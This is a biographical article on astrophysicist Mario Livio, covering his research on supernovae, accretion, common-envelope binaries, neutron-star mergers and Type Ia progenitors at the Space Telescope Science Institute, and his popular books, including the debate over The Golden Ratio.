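# Mario Livio: astrophysicist, Hubble scientist and author of popular science

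## Education and early research in Israel, to 1991

Mario Livio (born 1945) is an astrophysicist who worked for 24 years at the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore, which runs the science programme of the Hubble Space Telescope. He also writes about mathematics and physics for general readers. He says on his website's *About* page that he has published more than 500 scientific articles and eight popular books. Other astrophysicists still cite some of the theoretical work he did before moving to Baltimore, in Israel and on visits to American universities.

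### From Bucharest to the Technion

Livio comes from Bucharest. In a profile for the USA Science & Engineering Festival, *Black Holes, Supernovae and Dark Energy*, he recalls that his parents had to flee Romania for political reasons when he was a few months old, leaving him with his grandparents. He and his grandparents emigrated to Israel in 1950, when most Romanian Jews were under pressure to leave. He later served as an army paramedic in the wars of 1967, 1973 and 1982, and he was already a professor by the 1982 war. He names among his early influences a high-school mathematics teacher whose ability to solve unfamiliar, hard problems impressed him more than his teaching did.

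He studied physics and mathematics at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem and took a master's degree in theoretical particle physics at the Weizmann Institute in 1972. Two teachers there, Harry Lipkin and Haim Harari, made a deep impression on him, according to Weizmann Magazine's *Mario Livio* (2016). Later in the 1970s he switched to theoretical astrophysics for his doctorate at Tel Aviv University. The entry *Giora Shaviv* in Academic Tree, a genealogy of scientists edited by volunteers, lists Shaviv as his supervisor, which is consistent with their joint papers. In 1979 Livio, Michael Shara and Shaviv calculated the X-rays from a stellar wind flowing past a compact object, and a year later Livio, Oded Regev and Shaviv published a paper on a fluid instability in clusters of galaxies.

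Livio was a professor of physics at the Technion in Haifa from 1981 to 1991, according to Closer To Truth's *Mario Livio*. During the 1980s the Technion began filming some classes, including two of Livio's courses, for students who missed them while on reserve duty. He told Weizmann Magazine that the students' response made him think about explaining science to a wider public. He did not publish his first book until 2000.

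### Dead stars and how they explode

Much of Livio's early research concerns gas near dead stars. When a star like the Sun runs out of fuel, it sheds its outer layers and leaves a white dwarf, a slowly cooling core about the size of the Earth with half the Sun's mass or more. Its electrons resist being squeezed together, which supports the white dwarf against its own gravity, but only up to about 1.4 solar masses. A star that begins with more than about eight solar masses usually builds a core too heavy to be supported this way. The core collapses, in most cases into a neutron star, which has more mass than the Sun in a ball about 25 kilometres across.

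Both sorts of remnant can pull gas off a neighbouring star, a process called accretion. The gas has some sideways motion, so it usually settles into a rotating disc, where friction makes it heat up, shine and spiral inward. A gram of gas that lands on a neutron star releases about twenty times as much energy as the fusion of a gram of hydrogen. Livio's group in Haifa worked mainly on accretion. The Technion's *PhD and MSc Theses* lists him as supervisor of a 1989 doctorate on accretion flows, a master's thesis of the same year on the layer where a disc meets the object at its centre, and another in 1991 on cataclysmic variables, which are white dwarfs that accrete from a close companion and occasionally flare up.

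Stars explode as supernovae in two physically different ways. In a core-collapse supernova, the core of a massive star collapses and releases gravitational energy, a small part of which throws off the rest of the star. A Type Ia supernova starts from a white dwarf made mostly of carbon and oxygen. The white dwarf's pressure hardly depends on its temperature, so if the carbon ignites, the star does not at first expand and cool as an ordinary star would. The burning accelerates out of control and usually destroys the whole star. Type Ia explosions are similar enough to one another that astronomers use them to measure distances. Astronomers still dispute how the white dwarf reaches ignition, a question Livio worked on for much of his time in Baltimore.

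### Overturning a collapsing core

In 1980 nobody could say with confidence why the collapse of a star's core should produce an explosion. Buchler, Livio and Colgate (1980) described the problem in *Supernova Explosions*. The core falls inward until it reaches roughly the density of an atomic nucleus, where matter stiffens and the core bounces, sending a shock wave outward. Theorists hoped that either this shock or neutrinos, the nearly massless particles that the collapse produces in enormous numbers, would drive off the star's outer layers. But the success of the shock depended on fine details of the calculation, and the neutrinos were trapped because matter above about 10¹² grams per cubic centimetre is opaque even to them.

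Stirling Colgate of Los Alamos had proposed a solution in which the core turns over. Neutrinos stay trapped in the inner core, where matter is denser than that limit, and escape from the thinner layers further out. After the bounce, neutrino-rich matter therefore lies beneath matter that has lost its neutrinos. The depleted matter exerts less pressure at a given density, so it has to be denser to balance its surroundings, and a dense fluid on top of a lighter one is unstable. This is the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, which also makes water sink through oil. An overturn would carry the trapped neutrinos up to layers where they could all escape at once. A typical supernova needs only about 10⁵¹ ergs. In *Explosive supernova core overturn and mass ejection*, Colgate and Albert Petschek estimated the kinetic energy of such an overturn at about 7 × 10⁵² ergs, and the energy of the suddenly released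 neutrinos at a tenth of that.

The usual calculations could not show whether a core would turn over, since they treated the star as a perfect sphere in which matter moves only in or out. Livio, Robert Buchler and Colgate therefore ran a two-dimensional simulation, which they published as *Rayleigh-Taylor driven supernova explosions*. They gave the collapsing core a slight push, a centrifugal acceleration of at most a thousandth of gravity, and switched it off after about ten milliseconds, which left sideways motions at some 3% of the speed of sound. By 31 milliseconds after the bounce, the whole core was overturning, in a pattern where matter rises along one axis and sinks around the equator, or the reverse. When they started from a much finer pattern of eddies, most of the eddies merged and the large overturn eventually took over. In a control run, they artificially slowed the escape of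 neutrinos so that no unstable layering formed. That core did not overturn, which is good evidence that the layering was the cause.

The simulation did not produce an explosion. For that step the three relied on a separate one-dimensional calculation of how neutrinos from an overturn would affect the envelope, which Stephen Bruenn, Buchler and Livio had published in 1979. The core in the two-dimensional run also bounced too early, at well below nuclear density. Livio and his co-authors expected a more realistic description of the matter to make the overturn stronger.

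Heat could prevent the overturn. A shock wave heats the matter it passes through, hot matter is buoyant, and a hot layer on top of the core can hold the core in place. Buchler and colleagues estimated that the overturn would fail if the entropy of the outer matter, a measure of how strongly the shock had heated it, exceeded about 2.6 in the customary units, and they quoted a shock calculation that gave more than 7. They hoped the layer would cool within tens of milliseconds. Larry Smarr and colleagues reported a rival simulation with a stronger shock in *Rayleigh-Taylor overturn in supernova core collapse*, and in it the overturn stayed in the outer part of the core.

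Later work has contradicted the idea that the whole core overturns, but has supported the more general idea that a supernova cannot be understood as a sphere. Supernova 1987A, in a neighbouring galaxy, threw out heavy elements much faster than spherical models allowed, and Colgate was among those who then returned to two-dimensional simulations. In today's three-dimensional simulations, the shock stalls, neutrinos heat the gas behind it, and the resulting convection helps push the shock outward again. Heating from below drives this convection, most of which occurs outside the newborn neutron star. The mechanism that Livio and his co-authors simulated survives in a reduced form, as convection in a layer inside the neutron star.

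### Two stars in one envelope

In the later 1980s Livio took up a puzzle about double stars. Some white dwarfs circle a companion in a matter of hours, at a distance far smaller than the radius of the giant star that the white dwarf used to be. The accepted explanation, which dates from the 1970s, is that the companion was once inside the giant. As the giant swells, it spills gas onto its companion faster than the companion can take it in, and the gas forms a common envelope around the companion and the giant's core. Drag makes the two spiral towards each other, and the energy they lose can throw the envelope off. This phase probably lasts only a few years, and it is doubtful that anyone has observed it directly. In a later review, *Common Envelope Evolution of Binary Stars*, Livio considered the most direct evidence to be planetary nebulae (glowing shells of gas that dying stars eject) with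 a close pair of stars at the centre.

The usual way to predict where the spiral stops is an energy balance:

G M M_env / (λR) = α [ G M_core m / (2a_final) − G M m / (2a_initial) ]

The left side is the energy needed to remove the envelope. G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the giant, M_env the mass of its envelope and R its radius, while λ depends on how the envelope's mass is distributed. The bracket on the right is the energy the orbit loses as its separation shrinks from a_initial to a_final, and the efficiency α is the fraction of this energy that goes into removing the envelope. M_core is the mass of the giant's core and m is the mass of the companion.

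As an example, suppose a giant of 3 solar masses has a core of 0.6 solar masses and a radius of 200 solar radii, its companion has 1 solar mass, λ = 0.5 and α = 1. In units of solar masses and solar radii, leaving out G, the left side of the equation is 3 × 2.4 / (0.5 × 200) = 0.072. The process starts when the giant fills its Roche lobe, the region in which its own gravity can hold on to its gas. For a mass ratio of three to one, the lobe's radius is 0.476 of the stars' separation, so the orbit begins at 200/0.476, or about 420 solar radii. The initial orbital term is then 3 / (2 × 420) = 0.0036, so 0.6 / (2a_final) = 0.0756 and a_final is just under 4 solar radii. The orbital period falls from sixteen months to seventeen hours. The orbit shrinks this much because removing the envelope takes twenty times the energy in the initial orbital term, and the companion can supply it only by moving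 much closer to the core.

De Marco, Passy and colleagues (2010), in *On the alpha formalism for the common envelope interaction*, trace the first form of this equation to Alexander Tutukov and Lev Yungelson in 1979 and the version above to Ronald Webbink in 1984, with λ added three years later. Livio and Soker (1988), in *The Common Envelope Phase in the Evolution of Binary Stars*, tried to work out the physics behind α. They identified three parameters that govern the process: the efficiency, the importance of three-dimensional effects, and how readily the companion sets the envelope spinning. An envelope that turns along with the companion exerts less drag on it. They found that the envelope of an evolved supergiant can spin up early, whereas that of a normal giant does so only near the end. They also concluded that the efficiency "can be quite low". Their simplified three-dimensional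 calculation was one of the earliest of its kind. A later review, *Common-Envelope Evolution*, groups it with two others that together showed the gas leaving mainly in the plane of the orbit.

Almost four decades later, α is still poorly known. *Stellar mergers and common-envelope evolution* (2025) explains that a value of exactly 1 is unrealistic because it would mean that no energy was lost as light and that the envelope escaped with no speed left over. But α can exceed 1 if the equation leaves out other sources of energy, such as the heat of the gas and the energy released when its charged particles recombine into atoms. *A revised energy formalism for common-envelope evolution* (2022), which cites Livio and Soker for the idea of the efficiency, notes that the standard energy balance needs values above 1 to explain some white dwarf pairs. The value of α could also vary with the stars involved,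 according to *Simulations of common-envelope evolution in binary stellar systems* (2022).

The most thorough recent test, *The Best Guess* (Thai, Karakas and colleagues, 2026), compared simulated populations of 512,000 binaries with observed pairs of a white dwarf and an ordinary star. An α of about 0.2 to 0.3 matched the observations, though the widest pairs with very heavy white dwarfs also needed some recombination energy. Earlier studies of orbits longer than ten days had suggested an α near 1 or an extra source of energy.

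In the worked example, an α of 0.2 to 0.3 would reduce the final separation to about 1 solar radius. A companion like the Sun would not fit into that orbit and would merge with the core, while a white dwarf of the same mass would survive. The example only illustrates how much the outcome depends on α, since De Marco and colleagues warn against carrying an α from one version of the equation into another.

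### Merging neutron stars

Common envelopes are also one way that close pairs of neutron stars form. Such a pair loses energy by giving off gravitational waves, which are ripples in space, until the two stars collide. In July 1989 Livio, David Eichler, Tsvi Piran and David Schramm published a short paper in *Nature* on these collisions, *Nucleosynthesis, neutrino bursts and γ-rays from coalescing neutron stars*. They expected a collision to create heavy elements and to produce bursts of gravitational waves, neutrinos and gamma rays, with the gamma rays resulting from the neutrinos. Observations have since confirmed most of these predictions, though popular accounts of Livio's career often say they have confirmed all of them.

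The predictions were tested on 17 August 2017, when the LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy picked up gravitational waves from two neutron stars merging about 130 million light years away. The waves had the form that theory predicted. This was the least original of the predictions, and Eichler and colleagues had presented it as common knowledge. They had also cited an existing proposal to use such signals to measure how fast the universe expands. That method worked too, although a single merger gave only a rough figure of 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec, with an uncertainty of around ten.

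The Fermi satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays 1.7 seconds after the merger. It lasted about two seconds and confirmed the claim that mergers account for a subclass of gamma-ray bursts, the short ones. The burst was thousands of times fainter than usual for its class, probably because the merger produced a narrow jet that was not pointing at the Earth. The paper proposed that neutrinos and antineutrinos annihilate into electrons and positrons, which in turn yield gamma rays. The 2017 observations did not confirm this mechanism, and a simulation in the 1990s found that it fell short of the required energy by a factor of more than a hundred. Many theorists now prefer jets powered by magnetic fields.

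There is strong evidence that mergers make heavy elements. In the paper, Eichler and colleagues proposed that mergers host the r-process, in which nuclei capture neutrons faster than they can decay, building up elements such as gold and uranium. Schramm had made a similar case with James Lattimer in 1974, for a black hole that tears a neutron star apart. In 2017 telescopes found a new point of light at the site of the merger. It turned from blue to red within days, as a cloud of newly made radioactive heavy nuclei should, and in 2019 astronomers identified strontium in its spectrum. Whether mergers make most of the universe's r-process elements is less clear. Eichler and colleagues argued that the known amounts of these elements fitted a plausible rate of collisions, but that rate remains uncertain, and some rare kinds of supernova may also contribute.

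No detector saw neutrinos from the merger, but it was much too far away for this to count against the prediction. Detectors caught some two dozen neutrinos from Supernova 1987A, which was about 160,000 light years away. The merger was 800 times more distant, so an equally strong burst would have been more than half a million times weaker when it reached the Earth. Testing the neutrino prediction will require a merger of two neutron stars in or very near the Milky Way, or enormously larger detectors.

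## Research and posts at the Space Telescope Science Institute, 1991 to 2015

Livio moved to Baltimore in 1991, a year after the space shuttle Discovery put the Hubble Space Telescope into orbit. Astronomers anywhere can apply to use Hubble. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) organises the competition for observing time, plans the observations, and processes and stores the data. In 1981, NASA chose a consortium of universities to run the institute. According to STScI's *About the Institute*, it now also runs the James Webb Space Telescope and is a science centre for the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, which launched on 30 August 2026.

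When Livio arrived in 1991, Hubble's images were slightly out of focus because its main mirror had the wrong shape. The institute's staff relied on software to sharpen them until astronauts fitted correcting optics in December 1993. Livio started as head of the Archive Branch and later headed the Science Division, according to an author biography on a bookseller's site that dates only the first post. An undated biography, World of Books' *Books by Mario Livio*, calls him head of the "science program", which is probably the Science Division post. In a 2009 announcement, *Dr. Mario Livio*, the institute itself described him as senior astrophysicist and head of its Office of Public Outreach. He retired in 2015.

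He remained a theorist throughout, and joked to Rivera (2015) in an interview for El País that he hardly knows which end of a telescope to look through. He worked with observers, though, and in Baltimore he was most occupied with the question of what kind of star system produces a Type Ia supernova, which their data might settle.

### Why the limit matters

A white dwarf shrinks as it gains mass, so its centre becomes denser and hotter. In the standard model, carbon at the centre ignites just before the star reaches its maximum mass, the Chandrasekhar limit of about 1.4 solar masses. The runaway burning releases about 1.5 × 10⁵¹ ergs, three times the energy that binds the star together, and turns much of the star into radioactive nickel. The nickel decays to cobalt with a half-life of six days, and the cobalt decays to iron over the following months. These decays keep the debris shining.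 In 2014 astronomers detected gamma rays from the cobalt in a nearby supernova, SN 2014J, in the amount expected from about 0.6 solar masses of nickel. In *On the Progenitors of Type Ia Supernovae*, Livio and Mazzali (2018) considered this a resounding confirmation that a white dwarf had exploded.

There is less agreement on whether the white dwarf is always close to the limit. Livio and Paolo Mazzali thought that a large share are, partly because the total mass that burns is roughly the same in most Type Ia supernovae, even though the amount of nickel varies. The explosions also have to supply most of the manganese near the Sun, and they thought this required heavy white dwarfs because manganese forms only at densities above 2 × 10⁸ grams per cubic centimetre. They cited an analysis of 337 supernovae which suggested that a quarter to a half of normal ones come from lighter white dwarfs,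 but they suspected that its method measured only the iron-like part of the debris.

Most white dwarfs form with far less than 1.4 solar masses, and an isolated one doesn't gain mass. A white dwarf near the limit must therefore have gained mass from another star. It could draw gas from an ordinary companion star (the single-degenerate scenario) or merge with a second white dwarf (the double-degenerate scenario).

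### Livio's case for a companion star

Livio compared the two routes in *The Progenitors of Type Ia Supernovae*, a review he posted in March 1999. He wrote that not knowing the progenitors of such dramatic explosions had become "a major embarrassment". He used the phrase again in *Type Ia Supernovae and their implications for cosmology*, which he posted in 2000 and published in 2001.

Gas from a companion star has to reach the white dwarf at the right rate. Below about 10⁻⁸ solar masses a year, hydrogen builds up on the white dwarf and explodes from time to time as a nova, which blows off more mass than has arrived since the last one. Above a few times 10⁻⁷, the white dwarf swells up like a giant star and loses gas in a wind or a common envelope. Between these rates the hydrogen can burn to helium, but the helium may then ignite in flashes that throw it off. A white dwarf of 1 solar mass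 that gains 2 × 10⁻⁷ solar masses a year would need two million years at that rate to reach the limit. Most calculations for the whole Galaxy had found that companions could account for only about a tenth of the observed explosions, which occur roughly once every 250 years.

Izumi Hachisu and colleagues had proposed that a strong wind from the white dwarf carries away the excess gas and strips the companion's outer layers, which would let many more systems reach the limit. Livio doubted the stripping, because the gas might leave in jets that miss the companion, and because the wind would in any case deliver a hundred times less energy to the companion's surface than the companion's own light carries out through it. Even so, he did not think the number of systems was a serious obstacle, because there were so many possible kinds of companion and the calculations were so uncertain. Astronomers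 had also found white dwarfs, the supersoft X-ray sources, that seemed to burn hydrogen steadily. He was more worried that nobody had convincingly detected hydrogen in a Type Ia supernova, although a companion should supply some.

Mergers easily explain the missing hydrogen, since neither star has much of it. Two white dwarfs that orbit each other in less than about thirteen hours will spiral together within the age of the universe, and the predicted number of mergers was about right. Only one of the eight close pairs then known might have exceeded the limit, but Livio thought astronomers had not looked at enough pairs.

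Livio objected that a merger of two white dwarfs might not produce a supernova. The lighter white dwarf is larger, and within a few orbits the heavier one pulls it apart into a thick disc. If gas from the disc lands on the surviving star faster than about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ solar masses a year, carbon ignites at the star's edge rather than its centre. The flame then moves inward over a few thousand years, turning the carbon and oxygen into oxygen, neon and magnesium without an explosion. The magnesium captures electrons, whose pressure was holding the star up, and the star collapses into a neutron star. Livio had studied this problem with Robert Mochkovitch around 1990, and he saw no natural way to keep the gas from landing too fast. He acknowledged that most calculations of the flame assumed a perfect sphere, but he thought the few more realistic ones made collapse even more likely.

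He also considered double detonation, in which a white dwarf explodes at a mass well below the limit. A layer of helium on the surface detonates and sends a pressure wave inward, which sets off the carbon. Livio rejected this explanation for most Type Ia supernovae. The models of the time needed about 0.15 solar masses of helium, which would leave fast-moving nickel on the outside of the debris, where observers saw elements such as silicon.

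In both reviews he tentatively favoured a companion star. In the second he was more open to a mixture of origins, because a new survey had found that about 40% of nearby Type Ia supernovae were unusual in some way. He suggested that companions might account for at least 60% of the explosions and mergers for about 20%.

### A supernova with hydrogen

In 2003 observers announced that they had finally found hydrogen in what looked like a Type Ia supernova, SN 2002ic. This seemed to confirm Livio's preferred view that such supernovae involve a companion star. In *Have the Elusive Progenitors of Supernovae Type Ia Been Discovered?*, he and Adam Riess, a colleague at STScI, argued that it might mean the opposite. They pointed out that hydrogen this strong would have been visible in about 100 earlier spectra but had appeared in none of them. They reasoned that if companions with thick winds were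 common progenitors, observers should have seen a range of weaker and stronger signals, and concluded that SN 2002ic had to be something rare.

Livio and Riess proposed that a white dwarf had spiralled into a giant star and merged with its core, itself a white dwarf in the making, before the common envelope had fully escaped. When the merged object exploded, the debris hit hydrogen that the pair had thrown off earlier, which was by then some 200 times as far away as the Earth is from the Sun. The white dwarf could not have reached the mass limit for exploding by taking gas from the envelope, since it would have gained at most 0.001 solar masses in the time available. A merger required an envelope too tightly bound for the shrinking orbit to remove. Livio and Riess expected this in only a fraction of a percent of systems, which matched how rarely hydrogen was found in such explosions.

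The letter gave a plausible explanation of a single event, but the two acknowledged a main gap in it, that the merger might produce a neutron star and no supernova. Noam Soker and others later developed the idea into the core-degenerate scenario, a route for Type Ia supernovae in general. In this scenario, the merged star spins fast enough to support itself against gravity and explodes only after it slows down, often long after the hydrogen has dispersed. By 2018 nobody had simulated such a merger in detail. *Type Ia supernovae interacting with a close circumstellar material* (2026) still uses the idea, attributing the supernovae that show nearby gas to explosions inside planetary nebulae.

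### The evidence turns towards mergers

By the time Livio and Mazzali wrote their review, the case against companion stars had become much stronger. The best evidence came from SN 2011fe, a normal Type Ia supernova in a nearby galaxy. Hubble images from before the explosion showed nothing at its position, which ruled out a red giant companion. The explosion should also have stripped perhaps a tenth of a solar mass of gas from an ordinary companion, but SN 2011fe contained less than a thousandth of a solar mass of hydrogen, a limit that a later analysis lowered to a ten-thousandth. Hubble also found no surviving companion in SNR 0509-67.5, the remnant of an explosion about 400 years ago in a neighbouring galaxy, though it could have detected a star with 4% of the Sun's brightness. Nearby elliptical galaxies gave off 30 to 50 times less X-ray light than expected if most of their supernovae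 came from white dwarfs burning hydrogen.

The timing of the explosions also favoured mergers. Observers can estimate how long after the birth of a group of stars its Type Ia supernovae occur, and the rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the delay, t. Livio and Mazzali showed why merging white dwarfs should behave like this. The number of pairs with a separation a goes roughly as 1/a, and the time that gravitational waves need to bring a pair together goes as a⁴. Therefore

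dN/dt = (dN/da)(da/dt) ∝ a⁻¹ × a⁻³ = a⁻⁴ ∝ t⁻¹

The argument applies to delays longer than about a billion years. For shorter delays, the time the stars take to become white dwarfs matters more. A companion star would not produce this pattern as naturally.

Despite this, Livio and Mazzali still thought mergers left more questions open as an explanation of normal Type Ia supernovae. A violent merger should produce lopsided debris, but the light of most of these supernovae shows almost no sign of it, and a smooth merger might still end in collapse. In a 2016 simulation, repeated helium flashes heated a white dwarf until the helium burned quietly, so the star could grow after all. Livio and Mazzali called the continuing ignorance about the origin of these supernovae "somewhat of an embarrassment" and concluded that even the normal ones probably arise in several ways.

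Research since then has increasingly favoured two white dwarfs. *Nebular Fingerprints of a Violent White Dwarf Merger* (2026) describes growing evidence for them, but no consensus on either the companion or the mass at which the white dwarf explodes. Theorists have also returned to the double detonation, which Livio had dismissed. His objection was sound for the thick helium layers in models of the 1990s, but it does not apply to the much thinner layers used now. The thinner layers have brought the models closer to observations, according to *Multidimensional Nebular-Phase Calculations of Dynamically-Driven Double-Degenerate Double-Detonation Models for Type Ia Supernovae* (2025).

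SNR 0509-67.5 shows how hard it is to identify the progenitors of type Ia supernovae. *Deep MUSE observations of SNR 0509-67.5 reveal a double degenerate merger progenitor* (2026) traces the remnant to two white dwarfs, based on how its debris moves. Other researchers had already interpreted the remnant's double shell as evidence of a double detonation, but *On the progenitor of the type Ia supernova remnant 0509-67.5* (2025) offers explanations of the shell that don't require one. Companion stars also remain a possible explanation. *It's always the quiet ones* (2025) proposes that a white dwarf could quietly take helium from a companion and then detonate.

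Astronomers have confirmed only three pairs of white dwarfs heavy enough to explode as type Ia supernovae, according to *The supernova Ia progenitor problem in the 2040s* (2025). *A super-Chandrasekhar mass type Ia supernova progenitor at 49 pc* (2025) reports the discovery of one heavy pair, only 160 light years away, which is expected to explode in 23 billion years. Such pairs exist, as Livio argued in 1999, but three are too few to show that they produce most type Ia supernovae.

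### Supernovae and the accelerating universe

Cosmologists need to know where these explosions come from because they use them to measure distance. Brighter Type Ia supernovae fade more slowly, so astronomers can work out a supernova's true brightness from the way it fades, and its distance from how bright it looks. The redshift, or stretching of its light, shows how much the universe has expanded since the light left the supernova. In 1998 two teams found that distant supernovae were fainter than they would be if gravity were slowing the expansion, which meant that the expansion was speeding up. Saul Perlmutter led one team and Brian Schmidt led the other, with Riess as lead author of the main paper from Schmidt's team. Cosmologists call whatever causes the acceleration dark energy.

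Livio belonged to neither team, and he credited them with the discovery in his reviews. Rivera nevertheless lists the supernova work that revealed dark energy among the discoveries Livio took part in, which is wrong if it refers to 1998. Livio's contribution at that point was to ask whether the supernova evidence could be misleading. If distant supernovae were intrinsically about 0.25 magnitudes (some 20%) dimmer than nearby ones, the observations would not require a cosmological constant, the simplest form of dark energy. This could happen if one kind of progenitor produced most of the nearby explosions and another kind produced most of the distant ones.

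With Lev Yungelson, Livio calculated how the rates of the different routes change over cosmic time. They found that a switch from one route to another was possible in principle, because mergers should become rarer towards a redshift of 1 while explosions fed by companion stars stay about as common. In his 1999 review, Livio considered a switch highly unlikely, partly because about 90% of nearby supernovae looked alike, with no sign of two populations. The survey that found 40% of them unusual weakened that argument. In the later review he relied instead on the distant supernovae, which looked very uniform, whereas a switch at those distances should have left both types visible. Measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, also provided independent support for acceleration. He thought the effect of older stars having fewer heavy elements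 deserved more work, because it might change the density at which carbon ignites and so the brightness of the supernova.

He also described a test using supernovae from the early universe, when matter was packed more closely and its gravity should have been slowing the expansion. These supernovae should therefore look brighter than they would if dust or ageing progenitors caused a steady dimming. Hubble was the best instrument for finding them, and Livio joined the search Riess led. He co-authored the team's two main papers. In 2004 the team reported sixteen new supernovae and found that the expansion had switched from slowing down to speeding up about five billion years ago. In 2007 it brought the number of well-measured supernovae beyond redshift 1 to 23 and found that dark energy had behaved much like a cosmological constant even then. These results made the alternatives Livio had worried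 about much harder to defend.

No one knows what dark energy is. In Nautilus' *Mario Livio on 25 Years of Hubble*, Livio said the best guess was the energy of empty space, but noted that theoretical estimates of this energy differ from the observed value by many orders of magnitude. If the guess is right, the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, and in about a trillion years astronomers in the Milky Way will see no other galaxies.

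### What powers a black hole's jets

Livio also continued his earlier work on accretion. Many black holes that pull in gas shoot out narrow jets. A popular explanation, which Roger Blandford and Roman Znajek proposed in 1977, is that the jets' energy comes from the black hole's spin. The rotating hole twists the magnetic field lines that pass through it, and the twist carries energy away. Field lines that pass through the surrounding disc can carry away energy from the disc's rotation in the same way.

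In *Extracting Energy from Black Holes* (1999), Livio, Gordon Ogilvie and James Pringle compared the power available from a black hole's spin with the power available from the disc around it. Electric currents in the disc must hold the hole's magnetic field in place, so the three saw no reason why the field should be much stronger at the hole than in the inner disc. With fields of similar strength, the disc should usually supply more power because it has a larger area. They concluded that the hole's spin probably makes little difference to the total. This argument depends on the field staying weak near the hole. In simulations that Alexander Tchekhovskoy and colleagues published in 2011, infalling gas built up such a strong magnetic field around a fast-spinning hole that more energy came out than the gas had brought in. The extra energy must have come from the spin. The 1999 conclusion is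 therefore wrong for at least some black holes, though its reasoning still explains why the spin can supply much of the power only if the field near the hole is strong.

### Hubble at 25

For the telescope's 25th anniversary in April 2015, Livio assessed its record in a comment for *Nature* and offered suggestions for the future (Yirka, 2015, *Hubble Space Telescope turning 25 this month*). He counted more than 12,800 scientific articles based on Hubble's results (Nature World News, 2015). He also praised the telescope for drawing people into astronomy and for its effect on the public (Weizmann Magazine). In The Christian Science Monitor's *Hubble*, he called it "arguably the most successful experiment in the history of science". Livio was judging the telescope as an insider, since he had run public outreach for its institute.

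In interviews that year, Livio gave examples of what Hubble had achieved. Before Hubble, rival groups disagreed by a factor of two about how fast the universe is expanding, and he told Nautilus that the uncertainty was now about 3%. Greater precision has exposed a new disagreement, since the rate measured from stars and supernovae is higher than the rate inferred from the microwave background. He also cited Hubble's finding that almost every galaxy has a giant black hole at its centre, with a mass closely tied to the stars around it. In Science News' *Celebrating 25 years of the Hubble Space Telescope*, he named the history of star formation as a result that nobody had expected from Hubble. Star formation peaked about 10 billion years ago and has declined since.

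### Honours

The American Association for the Advancement of Science elected Livio a Fellow in 2009, along with 530 other members, for his "research on stars and galaxies" and for "communicating and interpreting science and mathematics to the public" (Newswise, 2009). He had been a Carnegie Centenary Professor in Scotland in 2003. He gave the Danz and Resnick lectures in 2006, the Iben lecture in 2008 and the Terzian lecture at Cornell in 2011. The Iben lecture honours Icko Iben, one of the theorists who proposed in 1984 that merging white dwarfs cause Type Ia supernovae.

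Livio has published 500 papers, according to his website. Older biographies give lower totals because he had published fewer when they were written. An undated one from World of Books gives over 300, and one on the website Edge, written after he left STScI, gives more than 400.

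## The popular books, 2000 to 2020

Livio wrote five popular books while he worked at STScI and two more in the five years after he retired. Only the first, *The Accelerating Universe* (2000), is about his own field. In it he asked what the accelerating expansion of the universe meant for the belief that nature's fundamental laws are beautiful. Many cosmologists had expected a universe with exactly enough matter to slow its expansion forever without reversing it, but dark energy ruled out this simple picture. The old ideal has partly survived, because matter and dark energy together add up to within about 1% of the critical density cosmologists had hoped for. A Booklist reviewer, quoted on Livio's website, thought the book raised the wider question of whether the human craving for order reflects real harmonies in the cosmos or just an unwillingness to face chaos.

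The book did not become a bestseller. Livio told Weizmann Magazine that he then decided not to write about his own research area, because he wanted to use the time to explore other parts of science. His next three books are about mathematics, which he called "what I eat for breakfast".

### The golden ratio

In *The Golden Ratio* (2002), Livio told the history of a ratio that Euclid defined more than two thousand years ago. A line is divided in this ratio, φ, when the whole is to the longer part as the longer part is to the shorter. The ratio satisfies φ² = φ + 1, so its value is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618.

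The golden ratio, φ, arises in the regular pentagon. If the sides have length 1 and the diagonals length d, two crossing diagonals cut each other into pieces of length 1 and d − 1. The two shorter pieces and a side of the pentagon form a triangle with the same shape as the one formed by two sides and a diagonal. Therefore d/1 = 1/(d − 1), or d² = d + 1, so d is φ. The ratio also appears in sunflowers, whose florets form at successive turns of about 137.5°, the angle that divides a circle in the golden ratio.

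Popular books also claim that φ appears in the Great Pyramid, the Parthenon and the paintings of Leonardo da Vinci. Livio concluded that the pyramid's builders most likely did not use it deliberately, and he was sceptical about most of the other cases. ChemEd X's *The Golden Ratio* explains that such claims often rest on a proportion that comes close to φ only when measured in a certain way. To show how easily this happens, Livio found numerological patterns in the dimensions of his kitchen television. Plus Magazine's *The golden ratio* praises this example.

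George Markowsky, a computer scientist at the University of Maine, called some of Livio's debunking half-hearted in *The Golden Ratio* (2005), a review for the Notices of the American Mathematical Society. Markowsky had debunked many of the same stories in a 1992 paper, which Livio used. Livio had written that it was "difficult to say for sure" whether the Parthenon's architects used φ. By Markowsky's figures, the temple is 228 feet long, 101 feet wide and 45 feet high. The ratios of length to width and width to height are both about 2.25, which is not near φ's value of 1.618. Markowsky knew of no credible evidence that any Greek artist or architect had used φ.

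Markowsky also accused Livio of starting new myths. Livio had presented Salvador Dalí's *The Sacrament of the Last Supper* as a prominent use of the golden ratio, because of the shape of the canvas and the huge dodecahedron, a solid with pentagonal faces, that floats above the table. Markowsky objected that the sides of the canvas have a ratio of 1.605 and that Livio gave no evidence of Dalí's intentions. The objection about the canvas is weak, because Markowsky himself had suggested that anything within 2% of φ deserves consideration. The objection about evidence is fair, but Livio was probably right, since Dalí had consulted Matila Ghyka, a writer on the golden ratio, about an earlier painting.

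Markowsky ridiculed a formula in the book that connects φ with 666, the number of the beast. Livio had called sin 666° + cos (6 × 6 × 6)° a good approximation to −φ, but it is exactly −φ, because both angles reduce to angles found in a pentagon.

A more serious complaint was that Livio had not credited Markowsky. Livio explained, as Markowsky had in 1992, that errors of 1% in two lengths can produce an error of 2% in their ratio, but did not cite Markowsky's paper. The two passages are similar enough to support the complaint. Livio also reproduced Markowsky's diagram of 48 rectangles, which readers could use to test their own preferences, but did not mention that Markowsky's audiences had most often chosen a rectangle with a ratio of 1.83. That result counts against the popular idea that φ is the most pleasing proportion.

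The book became a bestseller in the United States and Italy and won two prizes for popular books on mathematics, the Peano Prize in 2003 and the International Pythagoras Prize. Livio's website gives 2004 as the year of the Pythagoras Prize, while some other biographies give 2005.

### Invented or discovered?

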